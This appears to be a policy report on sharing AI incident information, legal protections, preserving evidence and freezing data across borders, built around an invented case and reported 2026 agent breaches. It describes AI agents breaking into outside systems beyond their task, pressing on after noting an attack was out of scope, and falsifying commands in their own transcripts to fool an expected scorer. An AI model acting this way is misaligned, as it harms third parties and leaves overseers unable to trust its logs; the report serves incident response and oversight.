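For a US developer, the obvious guide to sharing information with the government is the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry, developed it with the help of two exercises. The playbook has one checklist for suspicious activity and other information that a company volunteers before anything has gone wrong, and another for an actual incident or vulnerability. CISA checks the information it receives,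 adds what it knows and passes the result to partners who can use it. A company can ask CISA not to name it as the source.

The playbook covers cybersecurity and excludes AI safety. It would apply to an agent that breaks into another company's network, which is a cyber incident whoever or whatever carries it out, but not to a model that gives a user workable instructions for making a toxin. A developer needs another government contact to report the second case. According to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), many leading developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

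Most US industries also have information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, through which banks, hospitals or power companies warn one another. These centres can help a developer reach hundreds of companies it doesn't know. A centre's managers may pass a TLP:AMBER message to members, but they need the sender's permission to pass on one marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. If Alder discovered that its agent had tried the same password at dozens of hospitals, it could send one TLP:AMBER message to the health sector's centre instead of finding a contact at each hospital.

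### What audits found about automated sharing

CISA has run a much larger experiment in sharing since 2016. Automated Indicator Sharing is a free programme through which companies and government agencies exchange machine-readable indicators. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general has audited it several times, most recently in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), which includes these figures:

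| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The recovery in 2024 came almost entirely from one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the programme's public collection and 83% of its federal collection. Without that company, the total would have been below 2.3 million indicators. The total had collapsed in 2022 because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, which the auditors attributed partly to CISA not doing enough to recruit participants.

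The programme costs about $1 million a month. At that rate, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to $1.20 in 2024, mostly because one company joined. The number of indicators is weak evidence of whether anyone stopped an attack. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information, even while CISA reported growing participation.

The auditors asked 135 participants for their views on the programme and heard from only 10, all of them private organisations. Those who responded found it useful, but people who find a service useless may not bother to answer questions about it. An AI sharing channel should at least record how often recipients act on a notice, which it could easily do by asking in each reply.

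The volume would be a problem for AI companies too. Meserole urged Congress to favour information that recipients can act on over quantity, and the audits support that argument. Only an organisation with filtering software can manage a stream of ten million addresses, so a noisy channel excludes small firms even if membership is free.

### Distrust and the case for a fusion centre

Companies also complain that information flows mostly towards the government. Some of the obstacles are legal, because agencies can't simply send classified intelligence to a software company. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that inspectors general have reported long-standing barriers to sharing. It also notes that CISA planned to make it easier to declassify and pass on the unclassified parts of threat indicators. CISA maintained 1,991 private-sector security clearances in 2024, but these are of limited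 use if the holders can't tell engineers what to fix.

Staffing is another obstacle. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence, told Roll Call that CISA had been sending fewer alerts because of cuts in staff and money (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where government and companies would combine what they know. Government analysts may know which groups are seeking a biological weapon, while a developer can see what people ask its model, and neither can judge the danger well alone. Hersman argues that the need is greatest in biology, where government and industry have no established arrangements for sharing information. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has similarly proposed a single federal point for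 bringing together information on AI risks.

Hersman's main evidence is a June 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the cause was only a narrow jailbreak. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames the dispute partly on the lack of a shared set of facts.

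The same dispute also gives companies reason to be wary of a fusion centre. If a developer reports a jailbreak to the government and the government responds by ordering its model offline, other developers will hesitate to report one. A centre would work better if it were separate from the officials who can impose such orders and followed published rules on what it may tell them. Even then, a developer might reasonably doubt that the separation would survive a serious threat.

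Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than create new institutions, because building on trusted relationships is quicker. This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, which CISA and the sector centres have handled for years, but less so for biology if Hersman is right that there is little to build on.

### Legal protection in the United States

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of cyber threats with the federal government or each other. It also limits public disclosure and regulatory use of information they give the government, and preserves legal privilege, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* explains. To qualify, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat before sharing.

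The Act first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and has since renewed it for short periods. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), so on 5 December the protections had six days left. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

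Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. That would be a particular problem for AI companies, many of which are new to sharing.

Even while the Act is in force, it covers only some of what an AI developer might share. Its definition of an indicator includes malicious reconnaissance, security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control. All of these concern threats to computer systems or the data on them. Applied to common kinds of AI information, the definition gives roughly these results:

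| Information | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| The address from which an agent attacked a company | Yes |
| A software flaw that let an agent leave its test environment | Yes |
| A jailbreak that makes a model write attack code | Probably, if a model's safeguards count as a security control |
| Accounts that took part in a distillation campaign | Uncertain |
| A finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen | Probably not |
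| A rise in signs of psychosis among a chatbot's users | No |

Distillation is a difficult case because the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A developer could argue that industrial-scale copying through thousands of fake accounts is much more than a terms-of-service violation, and that business contracts are not consumer terms. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to add distillation explicitly.

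Outside the Act, ordinary antitrust law applies. It does not prohibit rivals from exchanging safety information, but it makes their lawyers wary of doing so. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A finding about a model's capabilities is more sensitive because it could reveal what a competitor will release next. Developers that agreed to cut off the same customer would run a greater risk than developers that exchanged the facts and decided separately. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to agencies.

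The Act protects a company for sharing, but it does not cover conduct that the sharing reveals. Alder could not use it to escape a claim over the break-in at Birch. The limit on regulatory use applies to a company's lawful activities, so it would do little to protect Alder if the break-in was illegal. Because the Act is an American law, it does not excuse a company from European privacy rules, under which even a network address can be personal data.

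This uncertainty gives lawyers good reasons to ask for more time, but a warning can lose most of its value while they think. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to review their sharing arrangements in case the Act lapsed again. A developer can do most of that work before an incident by having its lawyers approve a template for each kind of recipient and decide which parts depend on the Act. During an incident, the lawyers would have perhaps 30 minutes to object to the details, and then the message would go out.

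Warning the affected party should need the least debate. Alder may be liable to Birch whether or not it sends the warning, and if it stays silent while someone uses the stolen password again, it may be liable for the resulting damage too.

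## Preserving evidence of what an AI system did

Alder asks Birch in its warning to keep its logs, but Alder also has to keep its own records, because only Alder can show which model was running, what instructions it had and what it did before it reached Birch. Some of these records are lost unintentionally. For example, the contents of a test container disappear when its run ends.

### What to keep

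Like an ordinary intruder, an AI agent leaves traces on machines and networks. It also leaves a transcript of what it read and wrote, which often includes the reasoning it wrote out before acting. The July breach shows why a developer needs the following records.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Example from July |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, down to the saved copy of the weights | Which other systems might behave the same way | OpenAI's teams reported the main model's whole family shut down by 23 July, then found another version on 29 July |
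| System prompt and safeguard settings | Whether the usual protections were on | In later tests, the prompt and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| Tool configuration | What the agent could reach | Many runs shared one credential for the internal software server |
| Inputs and outputs | Who asked for what | One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents |
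| Recorded reasoning | Whether the agent recognised a limit | An agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its peers were doing it |
| Tool and network logs | What the agent actually did | Hugging Face checked the agents' logs against its own |
| Monitor decisions, including dismissed alerts | When the developer could have known | The alert of 27 June |
| Human actions | Who let the activity continue, and what responders changed | Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |

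Human actions are easy to leave out of the record, and an investigator who doesn't know about them can mistake a repair for part of the attack. According to OpenAI's chronology, temporary machines and storage that agents had created were deleted at 17:11 UTC on 19 July. The agents probably deleted them, because responders did not begin stopping the tests until 26 minutes later, but OpenAI does not say who did.

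A transcript is good evidence only if the agent could not alter it. The July agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to fake the transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the breach independently in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified a command or its result. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The reviewers found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones.

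OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs. But the reviewers worked from transcripts OpenAI had supplied as unredacted, so a developer should assume that an agent can corrupt its own transcript. The best protection is a second log that the agent cannot reach, such as network traffic recorded outside its container.

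### Why rerunning the model is a poor substitute

Engineers often investigate a software fault by running the program again, but an AI agent may do something quite different the next time. Models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change one word and then everything after it. If an agent misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the misbehavior won't occur in 1,000 reruns.

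The agent's surroundings also change. By late July, Hugging Face had fixed the flaws that let the agents in, the stolen credentials no longer worked, and OpenAI had disabled the message board. The agents' behaviour had depended on all three, and on what about 1,200 other agents were posting at the time. OpenAI had also encrypted and deactivated the model behind most of the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not run it.

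The weights are still worth saving because later tests can show how readily the model misbehaves and whether a fix has worked, even though they can't establish what it did on 11 July.

### The order of work

Three general guides cover most of the procedure. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, deals with identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. RFC 3227, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2002, sets out what to collect first. NIST's 2025 incident guide tells responders to record their own actions and protect the integrity and provenance of the data they gather. These guides were written for ordinary computers, but the steps suit AI incidents well.

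The developer should begin with a legal hold, an instruction that suspends routine deletion. Opening a security incident should be enough to trigger one, since it can easily lift an unnecessary hold but can't recover deleted logs. Someone also has to turn off automatic deletion on each system, because an e-mail asking staff to keep everything won't stop a server from erasing its logs every 30 days.

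Responders should next capture whatever will disappear soonest. RFC 3227 puts a machine's memory and running processes ahead of temporary files, then disks, then backups. For an agent, its container and any shared folder that other agents can overwrite are also urgent. Container resets in July wiped the records of an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board.

Capturing memory is easier when agents run on virtual machines, because responders can cut the machine off from the network, pause it and copy it with its memory intact. They can often contain the agent and preserve the evidence within the same few minutes.

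The next step is to copy everything else, selecting records by system and time period. OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. The reviewers discovered that agents had successfully faked commands only after a broader search produced 1,196 transcripts. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to estimate them from moments when an agent checked the clock. Developers can avoid this by logging the UTC time of every action as it happens.

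Responders should then compute each file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" has a hash beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" has one beginning 185f8db3. If a file has the same hash in December as it had in July, nobody has altered it in between. Anyone who can change the file may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it, so the company's outside lawyers should have a copy of the hashes.

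A hash cannot show that a file was accurate when it was hashed. OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they could not rule it out. Hashing the logs automatically every hour would have limited the doubt to the last hour before the agents gained access.

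The evidence should then go into storage that only a few people can open and no agent can reach. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. An evidence folder on the same network would have been at risk.

The chain of custody records who found, handled and held each item, and when it changed hands. In the invented Alder case, it might begin like this:

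| Time (UTC), 3 March | Person | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 13:52 | Duty engineer | Started the legal hold for case 0417 |
| 13:55 | Duty engineer | Cut the agent's virtual machine off from the network and paused it |
| 14:06 | Duty engineer | Copied its memory and disk to the evidence store and computed the hashes |
| 14:30 | Second engineer | Recomputed the hashes from the copy; they matched |
| 14:41 | Second engineer | Sealed the 14 Birch files without opening them |
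| 17:20 | Company lawyer | Gave an encrypted copy to the forensic firm, which confirmed the hashes |

### Whether OpenAI's clean-up destroyed evidence

When agents' activity crashed OpenAI's software server on 4 July, the company had to contain the incident and preserve the evidence at the same time. Willison's timeline of the company's Black Hat talk lists deleting the agents' messages as one of the repairs. OpenAI also told Wijk and colleagues that switching to a fresh server on 6 July had erased everything on the message board. But the company had kept the old server's storage.

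Copies of at least some messages almost certainly survive. OpenAI's chronology dates the agents' first known file on the server (07:59 UTC on 20 April) and the first post on the message board (12 May) to the minute, and the report quotes that post. Some of these details could have come from transcripts, so they don't prove that the saved messages are complete. The chronology also mentions a message on a second server on 17 June, but OpenAI has not said whether it preserved that server's storage.

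The reviewers could not settle the question. They saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and no message-board activity between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical steps from that period.

On this evidence, OpenAI preserved the server reasonably well but made too little use of it. The old messages included commands and credentials that agents had shared. The company still restarted its tests before its incident-response leaders understood why the board mattered, and agents were using a new board by the afternoon of 8 July. Before anyone approves a restart, someone should read the preserved evidence and explain how the new setup prevents the same behaviour.

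Preservation was much more useful on 20 July. OpenAI's responders saved the files in the agents' outside account while removing them from public view, and so found the Hugging Face credentials that led them to the source of the breach. If they had deleted the files without saving them, they might have taken longer to find the source.

They also disabled 311 message-board repositories, which stops agents from using them and may leave the contents intact. But they wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines, and OpenAI does not say whether they copied the disks first.

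### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

By 16 July, Hugging Face's AI tools had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. They rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of days.

Much of the evidence came from the machine the agents operated from, which a Modal customer had rented. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while expelling them. According to the company's later account, which Schneier quotes, investigators matched these logs to individual commands and to Hugging Face's own records, and grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters.

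The agents controlled the rented machine and could have tampered with its logs. The reconstruction is much more convincing because it matches Hugging Face's separate records. However, it covers only the actions the company could recover, so the true number of actions may be higher.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, through their providers' online services. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. GLM-5.2 did not refuse the requests, and it helped decipher most of the commands that the agents had encrypted and split into pieces. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis also did not send the attacker's data or the stolen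 credentials outside the company.

Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble even on OpenAI's premises, until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the cybersecurity filters. Before an incident, developers should either arrange this kind of access or choose a self-hosted model and test it on old attack logs. Hugging Face expects AI attackers to increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (quoted in Willison, 2026), so developers will probably need one of these models.

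AI analysis also needs checking. The reviewers at OpenAI relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One of their AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and the reviewers could not be sure that it had never deliberately misled them. Using an unrelated model would reduce the risk of deliberate deception, but people would still have to check a sample of its findings against the original records.

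### Why space is rarely the limit

Suppose 1,200 agents each produce a transcript of 2 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If each token takes 4 bytes, the transcripts need:

1,200 × 2,000,000 × 4 = 9.6 billion bytes, or about 10 GB

That fits on a cheap memory stick. Many of the July transcripts were longer, but even at 10 million tokens each, the total would be 48 GB. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per parameter, take 2 TB, which fits on an external hard drive. Copies of entire machines are bigger, but a company that trains such models can easily afford the 50 TB needed to copy a hundred 500 GB disks.

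Reading the record is far harder than storing it. The 1,200 transcripts would contain about 1.8 billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 60 working years to read them. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits over six days of AI analysis.

The harder limits on keeping evidence are security, privacy and promises to delete data. Model weights are valuable to thieves, and incident logs can contain working attack methods and passwords. On 19 July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests found encryption keys and attack code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the software server, and used them to regain administrator access. Investigators needed those files, but the files should have been in a sealed evidence store, with none left on the server. OpenAI later moved the main model's weights to restricted storage and began changing the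 keys that encrypt them.

Privacy matters most when a customer has misused a model. Transcripts of internal tests are mostly the developer's own material, while a fraudster's conversations may include the names and medical details of hundreds of victims. Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful purpose for keeping personal data and may not keep it longer than that purpose requires.

Developers have also promised many customers that they will delete conversations, and some business services never store them. A legal hold cannot preserve conversations that were never stored, and keeping everyone's conversations in case of an incident would break the promises to delete them. OpenAI faced this conflict in May 2025, when the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves.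 OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the obligation ended that September.

A hold should therefore cover only the accounts, systems and hours connected with the incident. Someone should review it regularly, for example every 90 days, and delete the material once it is no longer needed for an investigation or legal case. For services that store no conversations, the developer can still keep the model version, times and monitor decisions. It could also state in the contract that a severe alert suspends deletion for the affected account, so customers know about the exception beforehand.

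### Who should hold and inspect the record

The developer usually has to hold the original record, since it runs the systems and is responsible for the personal data in them. It may also have the most to lose from what the record contains. If a forensic firm keeps a copy, it is harder for the developer to change or discard anything unnoticed. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, and Hugging Face also hired forensic specialists. A copy held by such a firm protects the evidence, but the public may not learn what the firm finds, because legal privilege can keep its findings confidential when it works for a company's lawyers.

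Outside evaluators are more likely to publish, though so far they have done so on terms agreed with the developer. The three reviewers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and METR took no payment. They could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. Fortune reported that the review covered 7–13 July, but Wijk and colleagues say its scope formally began on 26 June. The difference mattered little, because virtually all of their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The quality of OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope.

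OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic scope and terms of the review. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private report. The reviewers acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators invited by a company will probably be less blunt than a regulator.

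They still improved the record considerably by noticing that the first set of transcripts was incomplete and asking for more. To test the final set, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely source for six more, so outsiders have a rough measure of how much is missing.

Anthropic agreed in the autumn to give independent evaluators closer access. It has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

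Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers know roughly how much is missing but must take METR's reasoning largely on trust.

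In mid-November, OpenAI announced comparable arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. A delay does more harm after an incident than in a routine assessment, because other companies may have the same weakness. A protocol could limit delays to 14 days and exempt any information that others need to protect themselves.

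Giving evaluators access to evidence doesn't ensure that it is preserved. If they arrive ten days after an incident, they can't recover logs that expired on the third day. The developer could reduce this problem by sending them hashes of all preserved files on the first day. The evaluators could later use these to confirm that nobody had altered the files. Confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse, because hashes of large files reveal practically nothing about their contents. The developer should also list every run that took place in the period, because evaluators can't tell from the hashes whether a file was left out.

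## Keeping and moving evidence across borders

The records of one AI incident may be stored in several countries. Suppose that in the invented Alder case the developer is American, Birch Health is Australian, and the agent connected to Birch through a server rented from a German hosting company. An investigator needs records from all three companies, and using them in court requires three different legal acts. Freezing means preventing data from being deleted where it is stored. Disclosure means giving a copy to an authority abroad. Admission means a court in that authority's country accepts the copy as evidence.

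A freeze preserves data but doesn't deliver it, though people often confuse the two. A hosting company can freeze a log within hours and still have no right to send it anywhere for most of a year. A log that does arrive may be useless in court if nobody can explain how the company recorded it.

### Instruments for freezing and disclosing data

| Instrument | What it does | Time limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
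| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | Freezes data; supports later requests for disclosure | Freeze of at least 60 days | In force since 2004; about 80 parties, including the US, Australia and Germany, but not China |
| Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Speeds up disclosure | 30 days for a provider to answer a direct request for subscriber details | Takes effect after five ratifications; Serbia and Japan ratified in 2023 |
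| US preservation letter | Freezes data | 90 days, plus 90 on renewal | In force |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Disclosure straight from a provider | Set by each order | US–UK since October 2022; US–Australia since January 2024 |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Freezes and discloses | Freeze of 60 days, plus 30; disclosure in 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Applies from 18 August 2026 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Freezes data; supports later requests for disclosure | Freeze of at least 60 days | Opened for signature in October 2025; takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification |

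A single ratification can change the status of the two newest treaties, so a drafter should check the official lists before relying on either.

Under the Budapest Convention, every party keeps a contact point available 24 hours a day. Australian police could ask the German contact to have the hosting company's logs frozen. The police must name the offence, summarise the facts, identify the data and say that a formal request for disclosure will follow. Germany generally can't refuse to freeze the data on the ground that the conduct isn't a crime there, although it may be able to raise that objection at the disclosure stage. Once the formal request arrives, Germany must keep the data frozen until it decides on that request.

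Article 32 of the convention also lets police in one member country receive data stored in another if the person with lawful authority over the data consents. If Alder wants to give Australian police its own test logs, it usually doesn't have to wait for the two governments.

The Second Additional Protocol would let police ask a foreign provider directly who holds an account. It would also speed up disclosure of stored data in an emergency, which it defines as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. An uncontrolled agent in a hospital's drug-dispensing system would probably meet that definition, but an agent that copied spending statistics would not.

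A US preservation letter binds the provider that receives it and doesn't require a judge's approval. Only a US federal, state or local authority can send one. Birch can't, and Australian police have to go through their American counterparts. The statute covers companies that provide communications, storage or computing services to others, so it would apply to the cloud company that hosts Alder's logs. It is less clear whether it applies to test records on Alder's own machines.

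The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that American authorities can demand data a provider controls, wherever the provider stores it. It also allowed agreements under which foreign police send orders directly to American providers in cases of serious crime. Those orders may not target a US person, which the Act defines to include a company incorporated in the United States. Australian police could therefore use such an agreement to obtain an Australian fraudster's messages, but not the contents of Alder's cloud account.

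The EU regulation lets prosecutors in every member state except Denmark order data from providers that offer services in the EU. Providers that refuse can be fined up to 2% of their worldwide turnover. The regulation serves criminal proceedings in those states, so Australian police can't use it. The UN convention largely repeats the Budapest rules on freezing data. Its main attraction is its reach, since China signed it in Hanoi, but signing alone doesn't oblige a country to freeze data.

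### Laws that stop data from leaving

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. Freezing logs in place is not a transfer, so the German host can do it if it has a lawful reason to store them. Sending them to Australia is harder. Under Article 48, a foreign court's or agency's demand is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, unless the regulation offers another ground for the transfer. One such ground covers occasional transfers necessary for a legal claim. Network addresses in a log can be personal data, so the host should send only the few hours that matter.

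France's 1968 blocking law prohibits sending commercial or technical information abroad for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, except through treaty channels. Penalties include up to six months in prison. US law generally prohibits US providers from giving the contents of customers' communications directly to a foreign government.

China's rule is stricter. Article 36 of its Data Security Law prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval, and sets no deadline for a decision. A company that violates it can be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) if the consequences are serious. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar prohibition. If Alder's logs were in Shanghai, its staff there could freeze them at once but should not send them to head office to be passed on to the FBI. Chinese officials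 would probably see that as evasion, and separate export rules might apply to the transfer anyway.

### What a foreign court needs

None of these instruments guarantees that a court will admit the evidence, because each court applies its own rules. US federal courts accept a qualified person's certificate that a copy is authentic in place of live testimony, and that person usually checks the copy by comparing its hash with the original's. Australia's Evidence Act 1995 presumes that a device which ordinarily produces a certain result did so on the occasion in question, unless someone raises doubt. Lawyers could raise doubt about an AI agent's transcript by pointing to the July agents, which faked commands in their own transcripts.

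Alder should therefore prepare one package that would suit several courts: the original files, the custody record and a signed statement from the engineer who understands the logging system. Engineers change jobs, and a court may not ask about the logs for three years, so the engineer should write the statement within weeks.

### A calendar for three countries

Three periods determine whether the evidence survives. The first is the time before data is deleted, which no general law fixes. Thirty days is common and is the default for most logs on Google Cloud, while Amazon's cloud service keeps its standard history of account activity for 90 days. The second is the time covered by a US preservation letter, which is 180 days if the authorities renew it once. The third is the time a mutual legal assistance request takes. The usual figure of ten months is an average for requests to the United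 States and comes from a review group that advised President Obama in 2013. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that six to 24 months was typical. Both figures are old, and ten months may be optimistic for some countries.

Now suppose that Alder fails to notice its agent on 3 March, and that all three companies delete their logs after 30 days.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent enters Birch's systems through the German server | All three sets of logs exist |
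| 24 March | Birch finds the intrusion, freezes its logs and calls the police | Birch's logs are safe |
| 31 March | Australian police send a request through the 24/7 network | The German logs have two days left |
| 1 April | The German host freezes its logs until at least 31 May | The German logs are safe for now |
| 2 April | Alder's logs reach 30 days | **Alder's logs of the intrusion are gone** |
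| 15 April | German authorities pass on traffic data that points to Alder's cloud provider | The police learn whom to ask |
| 17 April | US authorities send the provider a preservation letter | It saves only what is left |
| 1 May | Australia sends formal requests to Germany and the US | The German freeze continues |
| 16 July | US authorities renew the letter | |
| 14 October | The renewed letter expires | Anything left in the US is at risk |
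| 1 March, next year | The US answers, after ten months | |

The police lose Alder's logs even though nobody in this calendar is especially slow. They can't ask for the logs until they learn from the German data that Alder was involved, and by then the logs have been gone for 13 days. With a second relay server in another country, they would have lost more.

A careful official can close the 138-day gap between 14 October and 1 March. The Budapest Convention requires the freeze to continue while the formal request is pending, but the American statute mentions only one renewal, so US authorities would need a court order or the provider's agreement before October. Even a formal request sent on the same day as the preservation letter would leave about four months to cover.

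A voluntary hold can start much sooner. If Alder spots the agent on 3 March, it can freeze its own logs that afternoon. It also knows which German server the agent used, so it can write to the host the same day, 29 days before the police request takes effect. The host has no clear duty to obey a private letter, but it has little reason to refuse, since keeping the data takes only a few gigabytes of storage.

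American civil procedure gives Alder another reason to act. A company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant records, and a federal court can penalise it if it doesn't. Because the duty depends on what the company knows, it doesn't protect logs that expire before anyone notices the incident.

### When there is no suspect

Most of these instruments exist for criminal investigations. The Budapest Convention defines illegal access as an offence "when committed intentionally", and its rules on corporate liability depend on a crime by a natural person. If Alder's engineers gave an agent a harmless research task and it broke into Birch without being instructed to, there may be no person who committed the offence.

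Police can still open a case against an unknown intruder, as they would for any break-in. The instruments therefore work best while nobody knows who was responsible, and the grounds for using them weaken once the developer admits that its model carried out the intrusion. Prosecutors might still investigate whether somebody was reckless or tried to hide the incident, but a safety inquiry limited to why the model misbehaved can't send a request under the convention.

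Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that an Australian government review recommended options for a "failure to prevent" offence. If Australia made it a crime for a developer to fail to prevent such an intrusion, its police would have an offence to name in a preservation request. The United States might still decline to disclose the data if it had no equivalent crime. The offence would also give developers a reason to say less in their first notice, which could hinder investigators more than the extra powers helped them.

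### The Australian case

On 24 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model couldn't find the figures, it worked out how to run commands on the agency's server.

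Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out who told whom, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The dates below are in Australian time, so the intrusion falls on 19 June rather than 18 June as in Albanese's account.

| Date | Who knew or was told |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal; nobody notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
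| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute hear of it |
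| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

The entry for 22 September comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

OpenAI's delay mattered as a question of courtesy, but it also put evidence at risk. If Services Australia deleted logs after 30 days, its records of the intrusion would have been gone on 19 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI had recorded the incident. If it deleted them after 90 days, they would have been gone on 17 September, a week after the email and five days before the agency asked OpenAI for details. It is unclear how long the agency kept its logs. Some traces evidently survived, since the agency told Albanese, for his *Press conference* (2026), that the agent had written files to an internal server.

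*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. That is a reason to delay an explanation but not a request to keep logs, which needs only a system name and a date. OpenAI had both by 12 August. Services Australia had no reason of its own to save anything. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email (*OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Information Age, 2026).

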